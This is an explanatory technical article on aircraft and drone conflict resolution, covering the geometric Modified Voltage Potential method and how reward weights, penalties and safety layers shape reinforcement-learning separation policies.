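# Making learned aircraft conflict resolution safe: reward design, safety layers and hybrids with geometric methods

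## Conflicts, geometric resolution and learned policies

Aircraft conflict resolution means changing an aircraft's course, speed or altitude early enough that it does not come too close to another aircraft. Air traffic controllers on the ground do this for most airliners, typically keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Since the 1990s researchers have studied an alternative in which each aircraft broadcasts its position and velocity and an on-board computer works out the avoidance manoeuvre. Interest has grown with drones and air taxis (small electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry a few passengers).

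The main reason is the number of aircraft. Hoekstra and Ellerbroek (2021), in *Aerial Robotics*, point out that N aircraft form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, any of which may come too close. A control centre monitoring 100 aircraft has 4,950 pairs to watch, and doubling the traffic roughly quadruples that number. An aircraft that handles its own separation has only 99 others to watch, a number that roughly doubles when the traffic does.

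The on-board computer can find its manoeuvre in two ways. A geometric method calculates it from the aircraft's positions and velocities with a fixed formula, which an engineer can check by hand. A learned method uses a neural network, a mathematical function with at least thousands of adjustable numbers, which a training program has tuned by trial and error in a simulator. The network may learn ways of handling crowded traffic that nobody thought to write into a formula. But there is no proof that it will keep aircraft apart, and nearly all the evidence on how well it does this comes from simulation.

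### Predicting a conflict

Every aircraft has a protected zone that no other aircraft may enter. Seen from above, it is a disc of radius R, which is 5 nautical miles for airliners. Drones have no settled standard, but Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, give 50 to 200 metres as the usual range.

A loss of separation occurs when one aircraft enters another's protected zone. A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will lose separation within a set time if both continue as they are. Aircraft can therefore have hundreds of conflicts without losing separation if they resolve each one in time. A near mid-air collision is a closer and more dangerous approach, and the distance that defines it varies between studies.

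The look-ahead time is how far into the future a system searches for conflicts. In *Free Flight with Airborne Separation Assurance*, Hoekstra (2002) chose five minutes for airliners at cruising altitude, because a longer search added little and could cause needless manoeuvres. For two airliners meeting exactly head-on, about three minutes was the minimum that allowed a turn comfortable for passengers. Drones and air taxis fly more slowly and closer together, so a shorter time can be enough.

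The simplest way to predict a conflict is to assume that both aircraft will fly straight on at their present speeds. Researchers call this state-based detection, since it needs only the present state (position and velocity) of each aircraft and no flight plan. Put the aircraft doing the calculation at the origin. Let x be the position of the other aircraft, which the literature calls the intruder, and let v be the first aircraft's velocity minus the intruder's. The closest point of approach is the moment and distance at which the two would be nearest if neither changed course or speed. The time left until then is

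t = (x · v) / |v|²

where the dot stands for the scalar product of the two vectors. A negative t means that the aircraft are already moving apart. The distance between them at that moment is

d = |x − t v|

If d is smaller than R, the intruder's path cuts through the protected zone, and Pythagoras gives the time at which it enters:

entry time = t − √(R² − d²) / |v|

The system flags a conflict when d is smaller than R and the entry time is shorter than the look-ahead time. Some implementations compare t with the look-ahead time instead, which delays the alert slightly.

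Manoeuvres and measurement errors can both make the prediction wrong. In Hoekstra's flight simulator trials, airline pilots received sudden alerts when another aircraft turned or levelled off. The remedy was a new traffic rule that no aircraft may begin a manoeuvre that would create a conflict within the look-ahead time. Measurement error matters more for drones than for airliners, since a position error of 10 metres is a fifth of a 50-metre zone but about a thousandth of a 5-mile one. Rahman and colleagues added random position and velocity errors to simulated drone encounters and found that a single check caught fewer than half of the conflicts whose true entry time was exactly equal to the look-ahead time. The system repeats the check as the drones approach, so it has more chances to catch the conflict, but a designer cannot count on having the whole look-ahead time available.

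### Modified Voltage Potential

Once the system has found a conflict, it needs a manoeuvre to resolve it. The geometric method most often used as a baseline for learned ones is Modified Voltage Potential (MVP). Its name comes from an older idea that treats aircraft as charged particles that repel one another and are attracted to their destinations. Hoekstra, at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, rejected that version because it guarantees no minimum distance and makes an aircraft react even to traffic with which it has no conflict. Hoekstra instead adapted a more practical form that Martin Eby of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had published in 1994.

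MVP applies the repulsion to the predicted positions at the closest point of approach and leaves the present positions out of it. It first works out where both aircraft will be at that moment. It then draws the shortest line that would take the aircraft's own predicted position out of the intruder's protected zone, which always points straight away from the intruder. The length of this line is R − d, the depth of the predicted intrusion. Dividing it by the time left gives a change of velocity:

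Δv = (R − d) / t, directed away from the intruder's predicted position

The aircraft adds this change to its current velocity to get its new course and speed. In three dimensions, the same calculation also gives a vertical speed.

Two drones flying nearly head-on, 600 metres apart and closing at 20 metres per second, will be nearest to each other in 30 seconds. They would pass 20 metres apart, inside each other's 50-metre protected zones, which they would enter after about 27.7 seconds. MVP needs to add 30 metres of separation in 30 seconds, so it commands 1 metre per second sideways. If each drone flies at 10 metres per second, that is a turn of less than 6 degrees. If the system had detected the same conflict only 10 seconds before the closest approach, it would have commanded 3 metres per second, a turn of about 17 degrees.

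This sum leaves out a small correction. The sideways push tilts the relative path a little, so the drone would enter the zone by about 6 centimetres. The version of the formula that Rahman and colleagues use prevents this by enlarging the target distance R, here from 50 metres to about 50.06. In an exact head-on encounter, d is zero and there is no direction in which to push. In Hoekstra's version, both aircraft then turn right.

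The two drones coordinate without exchanging messages. Each drone's shortest way out of the conflict leads away from the other, so their commands point in opposite directions along the same line and the manoeuvres add up. Researchers call this implicit coordination. Negotiating by radio would take time, use bandwidth and require compatible equipment on every aircraft, and Hoekstra and Ellerbroek warn that in heavy traffic it could end in loops or deadlocks.

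Each aircraft also calculates as though the other will do nothing, so either drone in the example could resolve the conflict alone with its 1 metre per second change in velocity. When both respond, the predicted miss distance reaches 50 metres once each has made roughly half of that change, and both can stop manoeuvring. In Hoekstra's flight simulator, researchers switched off conflict detection in one aircraft, and the other resolved the conflict by itself. The crew would not have noticed a problem. A rule that gave one aircraft priority would remove this redundancy, since only one of the two would be responsible for acting.

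### Several conflicts at once

When an aircraft has conflicts with several others at the same time, MVP calculates a velocity change for each pair separately and adds them up. If the changes for two intruders point at most 90 degrees apart, the sum still contains at least the full change away from each of them. Changes that point further apart weaken each other. For example, if a drone has to move at 1 metre per second to the left to avoid one intruder and 1 metre per second to the right to avoid another, the sum is zero and it flies straight on. Both conflicts still disappear if each of the other two drones moves away by its own full metre per second, but the middle drone depends on them to do so.

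Other geometric methods look for one velocity that resolves all conflicts at once. For each intruder, they map the velocities that would lead to a loss of separation, a set known as a velocity obstacle, and then pick a velocity outside all the obstacles. Hoekstra and Ellerbroek report that MVP, which does not look for such a joint solution, did better than these methods in a set of 3,000 simulations at very high traffic densities. This is probably because a joint solution gives up implicit coordination, so two aircraft that each choose the best gap for themselves may choose the same one.

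Hoekstra and Ellerbroek also offer an explanation using an artificial case called the wall. A row of aircraft flies side by side at exactly the minimum distance, and one aircraft approaches the row from the opposite direction. A method that searches for a free gap finds none and may send the lone aircraft all the way around the row. Under MVP, the nearest aircraft in the row give way a little, which puts them in conflict with their neighbours, who give way in turn. This continues along the row until a gap opens and the lone aircraft flies through. Hoekstra and Ellerbroek present this as a hypothesis about why MVP does well, and it should be treated as one. Hoekstra, who adapted MVP, also belongs to the Delft research group that produced much of the comparative evidence.

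In dense traffic, an aircraft that turns away from one conflict may turn into another, so the next aircraft has to react and the disturbance spreads. This is called the domino effect. Sunil, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2018), in *CAMDA*, describe a critical density above which one unbroken chain of conflicts links all the aircraft, and they keep manoeuvring without ever reaching their destinations.

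Researchers measure the effect by running the same traffic twice, once with conflict resolution and once without. The domino effect parameter is

(conflicts with resolution − conflicts without resolution) / conflicts without resolution

If 200 conflicts occur without resolution and 300 with it, the parameter is 0.5, which one can read as one secondary conflict for every two original ones. A negative value means the manoeuvres removed more conflicts than they caused.

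For aircraft flying direct routes at one altitude, *Modeling Airspace Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Separation* (Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple approximation of the parameter: the traffic density divided by the difference between the maximum density and the present one. The parameter is 1 at half the maximum density, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. Because it rises slowly at first and then steeply, a system that performs well in moderate traffic may be close to the steep part of the curve. In the model, a longer, more cautious look-ahead time also lowers the maximum density, because every resolution makes an aircraft search fresh airspace ahead of it and a longer look-ahead enlarges that search.

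A recent simulation study from outside the Delft group suggests that MVP adds little to a typical flight's energy use but can add much more to an individual flight's. In *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated about 72,000 electric air taxi flights through a circular area 10 nautical miles in radius, with between 10 and 60 aircraft in it at once. The protected zone had a radius of 0.6 nautical miles and the look-ahead time was 90 seconds. With MVP, the typical flight used less than 1.5% extra energy at every density, while the worst-affected flight used 7% extra with 10 aircraft in the area and 44% extra with 60. No near mid-air collisions occurred, but aircraft may still have entered each other's protected zones. The simulation also gave the aircraft perfect information, kept them all at one altitude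 and used a power model that nobody has checked against flight tests.

### How a policy learns

MVP responds to a given geometry in the same way regardless of what else is happening nearby. For example, it does not slow an aircraft early when traffic is building up two miles ahead. Reinforcement learning is attractive because a network might learn this kind of anticipation from experience, but experiments are needed to show whether it then does better than MVP alone.

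*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) describes reinforcement learning as a loop between an agent and an environment. In conflict resolution, the agent is the program that steers an aircraft and the environment is a traffic simulator. At each step, perhaps once a second, the agent receives an observation, such as its own speed and heading and the relative positions and velocities of the nearest few aircraft. It returns an action, such as "turn 5 degrees left" or "slow down". The simulator then moves all the aircraft forward and returns a reward, a number that is higher for better outcomes. A loss of separation might subtract 1 point, and every second of delay a small fraction of a point.

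The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, and in modern systems it is a neural network. At the start it acts more or less at random. Training adjusts the network so that actions which led to higher rewards become more likely, and it repeats this over a great many simulated flights. The quantity to maximise is not the next reward but the expected sum of all the rewards to come:

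expected value of r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The conflict between the two drones lies 30 seconds ahead. With one step per second and γ = 0.99, a penalty 30 steps away keeps about 74% of its weight. With γ = 0.9 it keeps about 4%, and the policy has almost no incentive to act until the other drone is close.

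Value-based training algorithms, such as deep Q-networks, learn to estimate the total future reward of each possible action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Policy-based algorithms adjust the policy directly. Many current methods combine the two in an actor-critic design, where one network (the actor) chooses the action and another (the critic) estimates how good the choice was. Two common examples are proximal policy optimisation, which keeps each update small so that the policy does not suddenly get worse, and soft actor-critic, which rewards the agent for trying varied actions.

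Learning is also harder in air traffic because many agents learn at once. For each agent, the others are part of the environment, so the environment keeps changing as they learn. A common solution is to train all the aircraft together in the simulator, then let each one fly on its own local observations. Like MVP, the trained policy then needs no control centre.

None of this guarantees safety, because the objective is an average. Suppose the reward function deducts 1 point for a loss of separation and 0.001 points for each second of delay. One policy never loses separation but delays each flight by 3 seconds, for an average penalty of 0.003 points per flight. A second policy delays each flight by 1 second and loses separation once in 1,000 flights, for an average penalty of 0.002 points per flight. Training will favour the second policy because its average penalty is lower.

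Testing gives only limited assurance that a learned policy is safe. If a policy flies 10,000 simulated flights without a loss of separation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to traffic like that in the test. With more aircraft, other speeds or noisier data, the network will still produce a command, and nothing in its training limits how bad that command may be. Razzaghi and colleagues name certification, an authority's approval of equipment for flight, as one of the open gaps for learned systems in tasks such as collision avoidance.

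MVP's guarantee covers only two aircraft with accurate data that can complete the commanded manoeuvre in time, and it does not extend to conflicts among many aircraft. But an engineer can state those conditions in advance and check whether they hold, which nobody can yet do for a network of any size trained on simulated traffic.

### Measuring the result

Most studies first count losses of separation, either in total or per flight, and compare the result with the count for the same traffic when no aircraft avoids any other. Because a count treats clipping the edge of a zone the same as a near collision, they often report severity as well. Severity is the depth of the intrusion as a share of the protected zone, (R − d) / R, where d is now the smallest distance that actually occurred. If the two drones had ignored each other and passed at 20 metres, the severity would have been 0.6. A severity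 of 1 means that both aircraft were at the same point at the same time.

The domino effect parameter measures stability. A high value suggests instability but doesn't prove it, because traffic can also make room through a chain of small secondary conflicts, as in the wall example. The number of conflicts also depends on the look-ahead time, so comparing two systems is fair only if researchers used the same look-ahead time to count conflicts for both.

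Efficiency is measured by the extra flight time and path length compared with an undisturbed flight, and sometimes by the extra energy. A single conflict usually adds little. Hoekstra and Ellerbroek calculate that an airliner at 400 knots which moves 5 nautical miles sideways over five minutes flies 1.1% further. If one of the drones in the example did all the avoiding, it would fly about 301.5 metres instead of 300. Large increases come from repeated conflicts in dense traffic, and an average can hide them, just as a median below 1.5% hid the flight with a 44% increase.

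These measures pull against one another, and a policy can buy fewer losses of separation with long detours. How much a learned system gains or gives up therefore depends on where its designer adds protection, and there are six main places:

- the reward, which can make a loss of separation cost more during training;
- a constraint, which sets a separate limit on losses that training has to respect;
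- the allowed manoeuvres, from which fixed rules can remove the unsafe ones before the policy chooses;
- a geometric partner such as MVP, which produces the manoeuvre together with the policy;
- a safety filter, which checks each command and changes it as little as safety requires;
- a fallback, a trusted controller that takes over from the policy when a monitor detects trouble.

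## Choosing the reward weights for separation and efficiency

Changing the reward is the easiest way to make a learned policy safer, because it adds nothing to the aircraft and only requires retraining. Most designs add up several penalties and rewards, each multiplied by a reward weight that sets how much that goal counts against the others. Designers usually give separation a large weight and delay, fuel or comfort small ones. This does not give safety strict priority, though designers often describe it as putting safety first, because the policy will still accept a risk of losing separation whenever avoiding it would lower the expected reward more than the risk does.

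### What a penalty buys

Suppose a reward function deducts C points for a loss of separation and c points for every second of delay. A detour of T seconds costs c × T points. If the detour lowers the probability of a loss of separation by Δp, it saves Δp × C points on average, so it pays only when

Δp > (c × T) / C

In the earlier example of two policies, the penalty is 1 point for a loss of separation and 0.001 points per second. A 20-second detour loses 0.02 points, so it improves the policy's score only if it cuts the risk of a loss of separation by more than 2 percentage points. If that risk is 1.5%, the policy scores best by flying straight on. More training doesn't help, because a better-trained policy maximizes the same reward more closely.

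A designer can also start by choosing an acceptable trade-off between risk and delay. If a 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk should justify the 20-second detour, the penalty has to be 0.02 / 0.00001 = 2,000 points. Keeping the penalty at 1 and lowering the delay weight to 0.0000005 points per second has the same effect, because only the ratio of the two matters.

Discounting changes these figures. In the earlier example, a loss of separation 30 seconds ahead keeps 74% of its weight. If the detour penalty applies immediately, the break-even rises from 2 to 2.7 percentage points.

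### Very large penalties

Setting the penalty to 2,000 points makes the average penalty hard to estimate when losses of separation are rare. If a policy loses separation once in 100,000 flights, the average penalty is 0.02 points per flight. After 100,000 simulated flights, the random error in the estimate is still about as large as the average itself. A penalty of 1 point with a 2% risk of losing separation gives the same average, but about 50 flights are enough for that accuracy.

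Each training update uses far fewer than 100,000 flights, so most updates include no loss of separation and push the policy towards shorter routes. An update that does include one pushes the policy strongly the other way, against whichever commands it happened to give on that flight. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, deduct 100 points for a near mid-air collision, which they define as a separation of less than 500 feet. They use standard remedies against instability, such as rescaling the estimated benefits of the actions in each batch to a common spread and capping the size of each change to the network. But if one value in a batch is enormous, rescaling squeezes the others together, and the network learns almost nothing about delay from that batch.

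A large penalty can also make the policy too cautious. An untrained policy gives random commands and often loses separation. In *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Brittain, Yang and Wei, 2020), only 10 to 18 of 30 airliners got through the simulated sectors without a loss of separation when they changed speed at random. With a penalty of 2,000 points for each loss, the policy would first learn to stay far away from all traffic. It would then seldom fly a close but safe pass, so it would collect little evidence that such passes are harmless.

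Some evidence suggests that an oversized penalty fails to guide aircraft even after they lose separation, when guidance matters most. Isufaj, Aranega Sebastia and Piera (2021), in *Towards Conflict Resolution with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two networks, one for each airliner in a conflicting pair, on scenarios built from real European traffic. Every 15 seconds, each network could turn its aircraft by up to 45 degrees and change its speed slightly. The networks resolved about 93% of 195 test conflicts, 63% of those with a single command. But they failed in 12 of 15 separate test scenarios where the aircraft had already lost separation.

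Isufaj and colleagues suspect that the penalty was so large by then that the smaller reward terms could no longer guide the aircraft out. A constant penalty of any size has this weakness, because it is the same whichever way the aircraft turns until it leaves the protected zone. Another possible explanation is that the networks had little practice at starting inside the zone, because the synthetic conflicts they added to their data all began at least 60 seconds before the loss of separation. Isufaj and colleagues did not retrain with a smaller penalty, which would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

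### Penalties for getting too close

The most basic term is a fixed penalty for breaking the separation minimum. In the 2020 study by Brittain and colleagues, airliners follow fixed routes that cross, and every 12 seconds each one slows down, holds its speed or speeds up. The reward deducts 1 point at every step at which the nearest aircraft is less than 3 nautical miles away, so the total penalty for a violation that lasts a minute is five times that for one that lasts 12 seconds. (Brittain and colleagues call this a conflict, but it is a loss of separation in the sense used here.) In 200 test runs in each of three sectors, an average of at least 29.99 out of 30 aircraft got through without a violation.

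With a fixed penalty for losing separation, aircraft typically fail by grazing the edge of the protected zone. Badea, Groot and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy to steer ten airliners at once through a randomly shaped sector, commanding each one every 5 seconds. They deducted 10 points for each loss of separation, by far the largest penalty in a reward whose other terms were tenths of a point. The trained policy still averaged 0.52 losses per run, and in most of these losses the aircraft passed between 4 and 5 miles apart, just inside the 5-mile limit.

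The abrupt start of the penalty is a likelier cause of these slight intrusions than the reward weights. A pass at 5.1 miles earns the same as one at 8, so the best route under this reward runs close to the edge of the zone, and any small steering error puts the aircraft inside. The weights already favor staying outside. At a relative speed of 450 knots, a pass at 4.8 miles puts the aircraft inside the zone for about 22 seconds, or four to five steps, and loses 40 to 50 points. Moving the pass out to 5 miles would take an early turn of about one degree and lose roughly 0.1 points. A designer who finds minimum distances bunched just below the limit can train with a slightly larger zone, so that slight intrusions into it stay outside the real one. Badea and colleagues point out that a policy that keeps larger distances makes larger deviations and burns more fuel.

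A graded penalty, which grows as aircraft get closer, is another way to avoid a sudden jump in the penalty at the separation limit. Between 3 and 10 miles, the 2020 reward of Brittain and colleagues adds −α + δ × d, where d is the distance to the nearest aircraft. This term is meant to penalise an aircraft as it approaches the limit, but with the printed values, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is positive, rising from +0.05 at 3 miles to almost +0.4 at 10. An aircraft would therefore earn points for having a neighbour nearby. The printed δ is probably a misprint, since a value of 0.01 would make the penalty shrink to zero at 10 miles.

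Even with the right sign, a graded penalty lowers the reward for flying that breaks no rule. With a δ of 0.01, an airliner that follows another at a legal 5 miles loses 0.05 points every 12 seconds. Over ten minutes it loses 2.5 points, more than the 2 points it would lose for spending two steps inside the 3-mile limit. If overtaking through a brief violation ended the pairing, the airliner would score higher by overtaking.

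Other designs scale the penalty according to the predicted conflict. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) bases it on the smallest predicted distance between two aircraft and increases it as they get closer. Aziz and Wei base it on time, so the penalty is zero when the predicted loss of separation is at the far end of the look-ahead time and reaches its maximum when the loss is immediate. If the aircraft do lose separation, a second penalty grows from zero at the edge of the protected zone to its maximum at 500 feet. Because this penalty shrinks as the aircraft move apart, it gives them guidance inside the zone that a constant penalty does not.

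### Penalties for manoeuvres

Without a penalty for manoeuvring, a policy may manoeuvre aircraft that are not in conflict. In earlier work, Brittain and colleagues kept aircraft separated without penalising speed changes. In 2020 they added a penalty of 0.001 per change so that aircraft would normally hold their speed, and deliberately made it much smaller than the separation terms.

The size of each penalty also affects which manoeuvres the policy chooses. In *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2023) simulated air taxis on stacked routes over New York City. Their reward function subtracts 0.001 points for a speed change, 0.01 for a climb or descent, and 1 for a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. When at least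 95% of the aircraft used the policy, near mid-air collisions fell to about 5% of the number without any avoidance. Most of the policy's commands were to hold speed or altitude.

Badea and colleagues set a much larger penalty for using altitude. In one version of their experiment, aircraft could also move to a second flight level, where traffic on the main level did not count as a threat. To make this a last resort, they deducted 9 points for an aircraft on that level. The policy never learned to use it, and losses of separation rose from 0.52 to 0.88 per run. They suggest that the simulated traffic contained too few situations that required a climb, and that the up-or-down choice fitted badly with the continuous commands for heading and speed.

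A simpler explanation is that the penalty for climbing was too close to the penalty for losing separation. The penalty is 9 points for a step on the second level and 10 for a step in loss of separation, so climbing increases the expected reward only if a loss is more than 90% likely without it. The threshold falls to 45% if the rewards are summed, because the penalty for a loss then counts once for each of the two aircraft. In a simulation with fewer than one loss per run, the policy would seldom have been in a situation where a loss was that likely, while every exploratory climb reduced its reward by 9 points.

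Nilsson, Unger and Eilertsen (2025) found in *Self-Prioritizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Conflict Resolution in Air Traffic Control* that the form of a manoeuvre penalty matters as much as its size. In their simulator, 10 to 20 airliners cross a square sector at one altitude, and the policy can turn each of them by up to 22.5 degrees every 5 seconds. One version of the policy used the reward of Badea and colleagues, which has no penalty for turning. Another version's reward subtracted 0.1 points for each radian turned. With both rewards, each aircraft made between 93 and 100 turns of at least one degree during its flight.

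The proportional penalty failed because ten turns of 2 degrees received the same total penalty as one turn of 20 degrees. Nilsson and colleagues then tried a fixed penalty of 0.1 points per turn and ignored turns smaller than one degree. This reduced the number of turns to between 19 and 24, with only slightly more losses of separation. Lengthening the time step from 5 to 20 seconds reduced the number further, to between 7 and 16, but losses of separation rose markedly and routes became longer.

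Limiting turns with a rule instead of a penalty worked best. Each network also gave its proposed turn a priority, and the simulator carried out only the turn with the highest priority, or none if all the priorities were negative. With a small penalty for high priorities, aircraft made between 1.7 and 2.7 turns each and lost separation about as often as with the fixed penalty. Constant small commands are workable for an on-board computer, which can turn a drone every few seconds, but not for a controller who has to read each turn to a pilot over the radio.

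### Charging for delay and rewarding progress

Most designs also penalise time. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) deducts 0.001 points per step and 0.5 points for each loss of separation, defined as coming within 10 kilometres of another aircraft, and gives 1 point on arrival. A flight that has not arrived after 1,000 steps counts as a failure and typically loses another 0.5 points. With these values, an aircraft that arrives after 500 steps and loses separation three times scores 1 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 point, while one that never loses separation but runs out of time scores −1.5. If a sector is so crowded that waiting means running out of time, the reward favours continuing despite losses of separation.

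The per-step penalty in a reward function can understate the full penalty for delay, because discounting also reduces the arrival reward with every step that the aircraft is late. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the destination is 100 steps away, an arrival reward of 1 point is worth 0.366 points now, and one more step of delay lowers that by 0.0037. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, deduct 0.0001 points per step and give 1 point on arrival. With the same discount factor and distance, the loss from discounting would be 37 times the per-step deduction.

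An aircraft should also receive its arrival reward only once. *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (2026) gives this reward only if the aircraft was not already at its goal, so it cannot collect the reward again by staying there.

A reward given only at the end provides the policy with little guidance on a long flight, so some designers reward progress along the way. Badea and colleagues give 0.1 points for every step in which an aircraft flies straight at its destination. The reward falls to zero when the aircraft is about 29 degrees off and to about −0.5 when it flies directly away. These rewards stop on arrival, so a slower flight accumulates more of them, and the separate penalty for leaving the preferred speed has to outweigh this. Isufaj and colleagues avoid the problem by making every term negative. They penalise the time until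 separation is lost, deviations from track and speed, fuel consumption, new conflicts and the complexity of the surrounding traffic, but do not report the weights. They argue that positive rewards can lead agents to accumulate points and resolve the conflict inefficiently.

The air taxis of Aziz and Wei earn a reward at every step for flying close to their desired speed, but only while no conflict lies within the look-ahead time. This stops the policy from earning points for speed while it flies towards a predicted loss of separation. But even a small reward per step adds up over a long flight. At one step per second and a discount factor of 0.99, 1 point per step is worth up to 100 points, the same as the penalty for a near mid-air collision.

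The opposite failure is needless slowing. An aircraft that controls only its speed can avoid a crossing aircraft by waiting, and air taxis can wait in the air until their batteries run low. Two air taxis that both hover to let the other pass may remain stuck. Aziz and Wei had to remove any aircraft that was more than 20 minutes late so that their simulations would end. Brittain and colleagues (2023) deduct 0.001 points for every 4 seconds in the air to discourage holding, and attribute the policy's use of "speed up" commands to this penalty.

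Averages make it hard to tell needless slowing from necessary slowing. In one of Aziz and Wei's test sectors, aircraft flew within 10 knots of their desired speed 84% of the time when there were at most five aircraft, and 55% of the time when there were eleven or more. Some of that difference is slowing needed to keep aircraft safely separated in heavy traffic. A cleaner test is to run the policy on a single aircraft in an otherwise empty sector, where any slowing is needless.

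### Individual and shared rewards

When many aircraft learn together, the designer must also decide which aircraft to penalize for a loss of separation. If each aircraft's reward includes only its own penalties, each aircraft in a conflict gets the highest reward when the other one makes the detour. Sharing one reward among all aircraft removes this incentive but makes it harder to determine how each aircraft's commands affected the result.

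The 2020 design by Brittain and colleagues lies between these. All aircraft have the same reward function, and when two lose separation, only those two are penalised. Isufaj and colleagues train each network on its own reward and on the sum for the pair. One aircraft turned by less than 5 degrees and left the rest to the other in only 1% of their scenarios. But coordination was poorer than this suggests, because both aircraft turned the same way in 83% of the resolved conflicts, and the second network turned its aircraft by 31 degrees on average, compared with 20 for the first. Isufaj and colleagues call this unnatural and doubt that controllers would accept it.

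Badea and colleagues give every aircraft the sum of the rewards of all aircraft in the sector. This also penalises an aircraft that forces two others together without losing separation itself. But the shared total creates a credit assignment problem. When one aircraft turns 20 degrees off its direct course, the total changes by about 0.07 points per step. If two other aircraft lose separation at the same moment, the total falls by 20, and the first aircraft's policy cannot easily learn that its turn did not cause the drop.

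The way training accounts for a shared reward can affect safety even when the reward weights stay the same. In the simulator of Nilsson and colleagues, aircraft leave the sector one by one. Their first training method marked an aircraft as finished only when the whole run ended, so training went on as if aircraft that had left could still earn rewards. Marking each aircraft as finished when it left cut the losses of separation per aircraft from 1.72 to 0.76 with 15 aircraft and four observed neighbours.

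### Comparing and varying the weights

The raw weights of two reward designs are hard to compare because one may use values in the tens and the other in the thousandths. Within each design, the ratio of the separation weight to the efficiency weight shows how much efficiency is worth losing to avoid one penalty for lost separation.

| Design | Charge for separation | Charge for efficiency | One separation charge equals |
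|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.5 per loss of separation | 0.0001 per step | 5,000 steps |
| *Diffusion-RL* | 0.5 per loss of separation | 0.001 per step | 500 steps |
| Brittain and colleagues, 2020 | 1 per 12 seconds in loss of separation | 0.001 per speed change | 1,000 speed changes |
| Brittain and colleagues, 2023 | 1 per 4 seconds in near mid-air collision | 0.001 per 4 seconds in the air | 4,000 seconds |
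| Badea and colleagues | 10 per 5 seconds in loss of separation | 9 per 5 seconds on the second level | 5.6 seconds on the second level |
| Nilsson and colleagues, fixed charge | 10 per 5 seconds in loss of separation | 0.1 per turn | 100 turns |

None of these rewards penalizes a loss of separation nearly enough to justify a detour that removes a risk of 1 in 100,000. Counting only the explicit penalties, a 20-step detour increases the expected return under the reward of Wang and colleagues only if it cuts the risk of a loss of separation by more than 0.4 percentage points, or 1 in 250. Under the *Diffusion-RL* reward, the reduction must exceed 4 percentage points. The trained policies may still have loss rates below these thresholds, because many detours incur smaller penalties and most remove more risk. But a designer should not expect training to produce very low loss rates if the reward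 doesn't favor the detours needed to reach them.

Few of these studies trained the same policy with several sets of weights, which would show directly what each weight does. Murthy, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM*, are an exception. Their air taxis fly over Austin, Texas, and choose between five altitudes from 1,000 to 3,000 feet. Flying higher makes less noise on the ground, but each extra 500 feet adds about 5% to the energy for the trip. Separation improves when the aircraft spread out over all five altitudes. Murthy and colleagues varied two weights at a time, separation with energy and separation with noise, keeping the sum of each pair at 1 and retraining for each setting. They report trade-offs among all three goals in heavy traffic, with no setting best for all of them.

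A planner that calculates routes rather than learning them can show the same trade-off without retraining. *Solution space path planning* (2026) describes one for airliners under a controller's supervision, with a weight between 0 and 1 on separation and the rest on delay. As the weight rises, average separation and average delay both rise, most sharply at 1, where delay no longer counts. The trade-off is clear with two aircraft, but with 20 the planner sometimes fails to find a path. The resulting losses of separation cancel much of the benefit of a higher weight, so raising it does not guarantee more separation.

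The same reward weights can also give different results in different networks. Aziz and Wei trained networks with one, two and three layers on the same reward, with three training attempts per network, and tested each network in 1,000 runs. The three-layer network kept aircraft near their desired speed 72% of the time, compared with 70% for the one-layer network, but it had 0.037 near mid-air collisions per run, compared with 0.002. The two-layer network had the fewest, at 0.001 per run, but kept aircraft near their desired speed only 65% of the time.

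Aziz and Wei suggest that the three-layer network's safety was poor because it may have concentrated too much on the steady reward for speed, or may have needed more training. Their training curves support the second explanation. The three-layer network finished with the lowest total reward of the three networks, 75 against 83 for the one-layer network, so it had learned a worse policy rather than exploited the reward weights to score higher. Before changing the reward weights because a policy is disappointing, a designer should therefore check whether a safer policy would have scored higher under the existing ones, since in that case the weights are not the problem.

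### Separate value networks for safety and efficiency

A single total also hides why the policy prefers an action. An estimated future reward of 0.4 could belong to a fast, risky route or a slow, safe one. Wang and colleagues therefore split the reward in two. The goal reward contains the point for arriving and the small charge per step, and the safety reward contains the deductions of 1 point for a near mid-air collision and 0.5 for a loss of separation. One network learns to estimate the future goal reward of each action, Q_goal, and a second network learns the future safety reward, Q_safety. Since the two rewards add up to the original one, so do the values:

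Q = Q_goal + Q_safety

Choosing the action with the highest sum would give the same policy as before, at least if both networks were perfectly accurate. Instead, the system first discards every action whose safety value is below a threshold, then picks the highest sum among the rest. The threshold is the average safety value of the nine available actions (three speed changes combined with three turns), so at least one action always remains.

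Wang and colleagues tested this with a learned policy flying one aircraft across a field of other aircraft, each on a fixed route at constant speed. With ten routes, the split cut near mid-air collisions from 11.8% to 2.0% of 500 runs. Average steps to the destination rose from 217 to 316, and 1.8% of flights failed to arrive within 1,000 steps, up from none. With five routes, near mid-air collisions fell from 7.0% to 0.6% and average steps rose from 214 to 321. With more than 20 routes, the split's advantage in losses of separation shrank.

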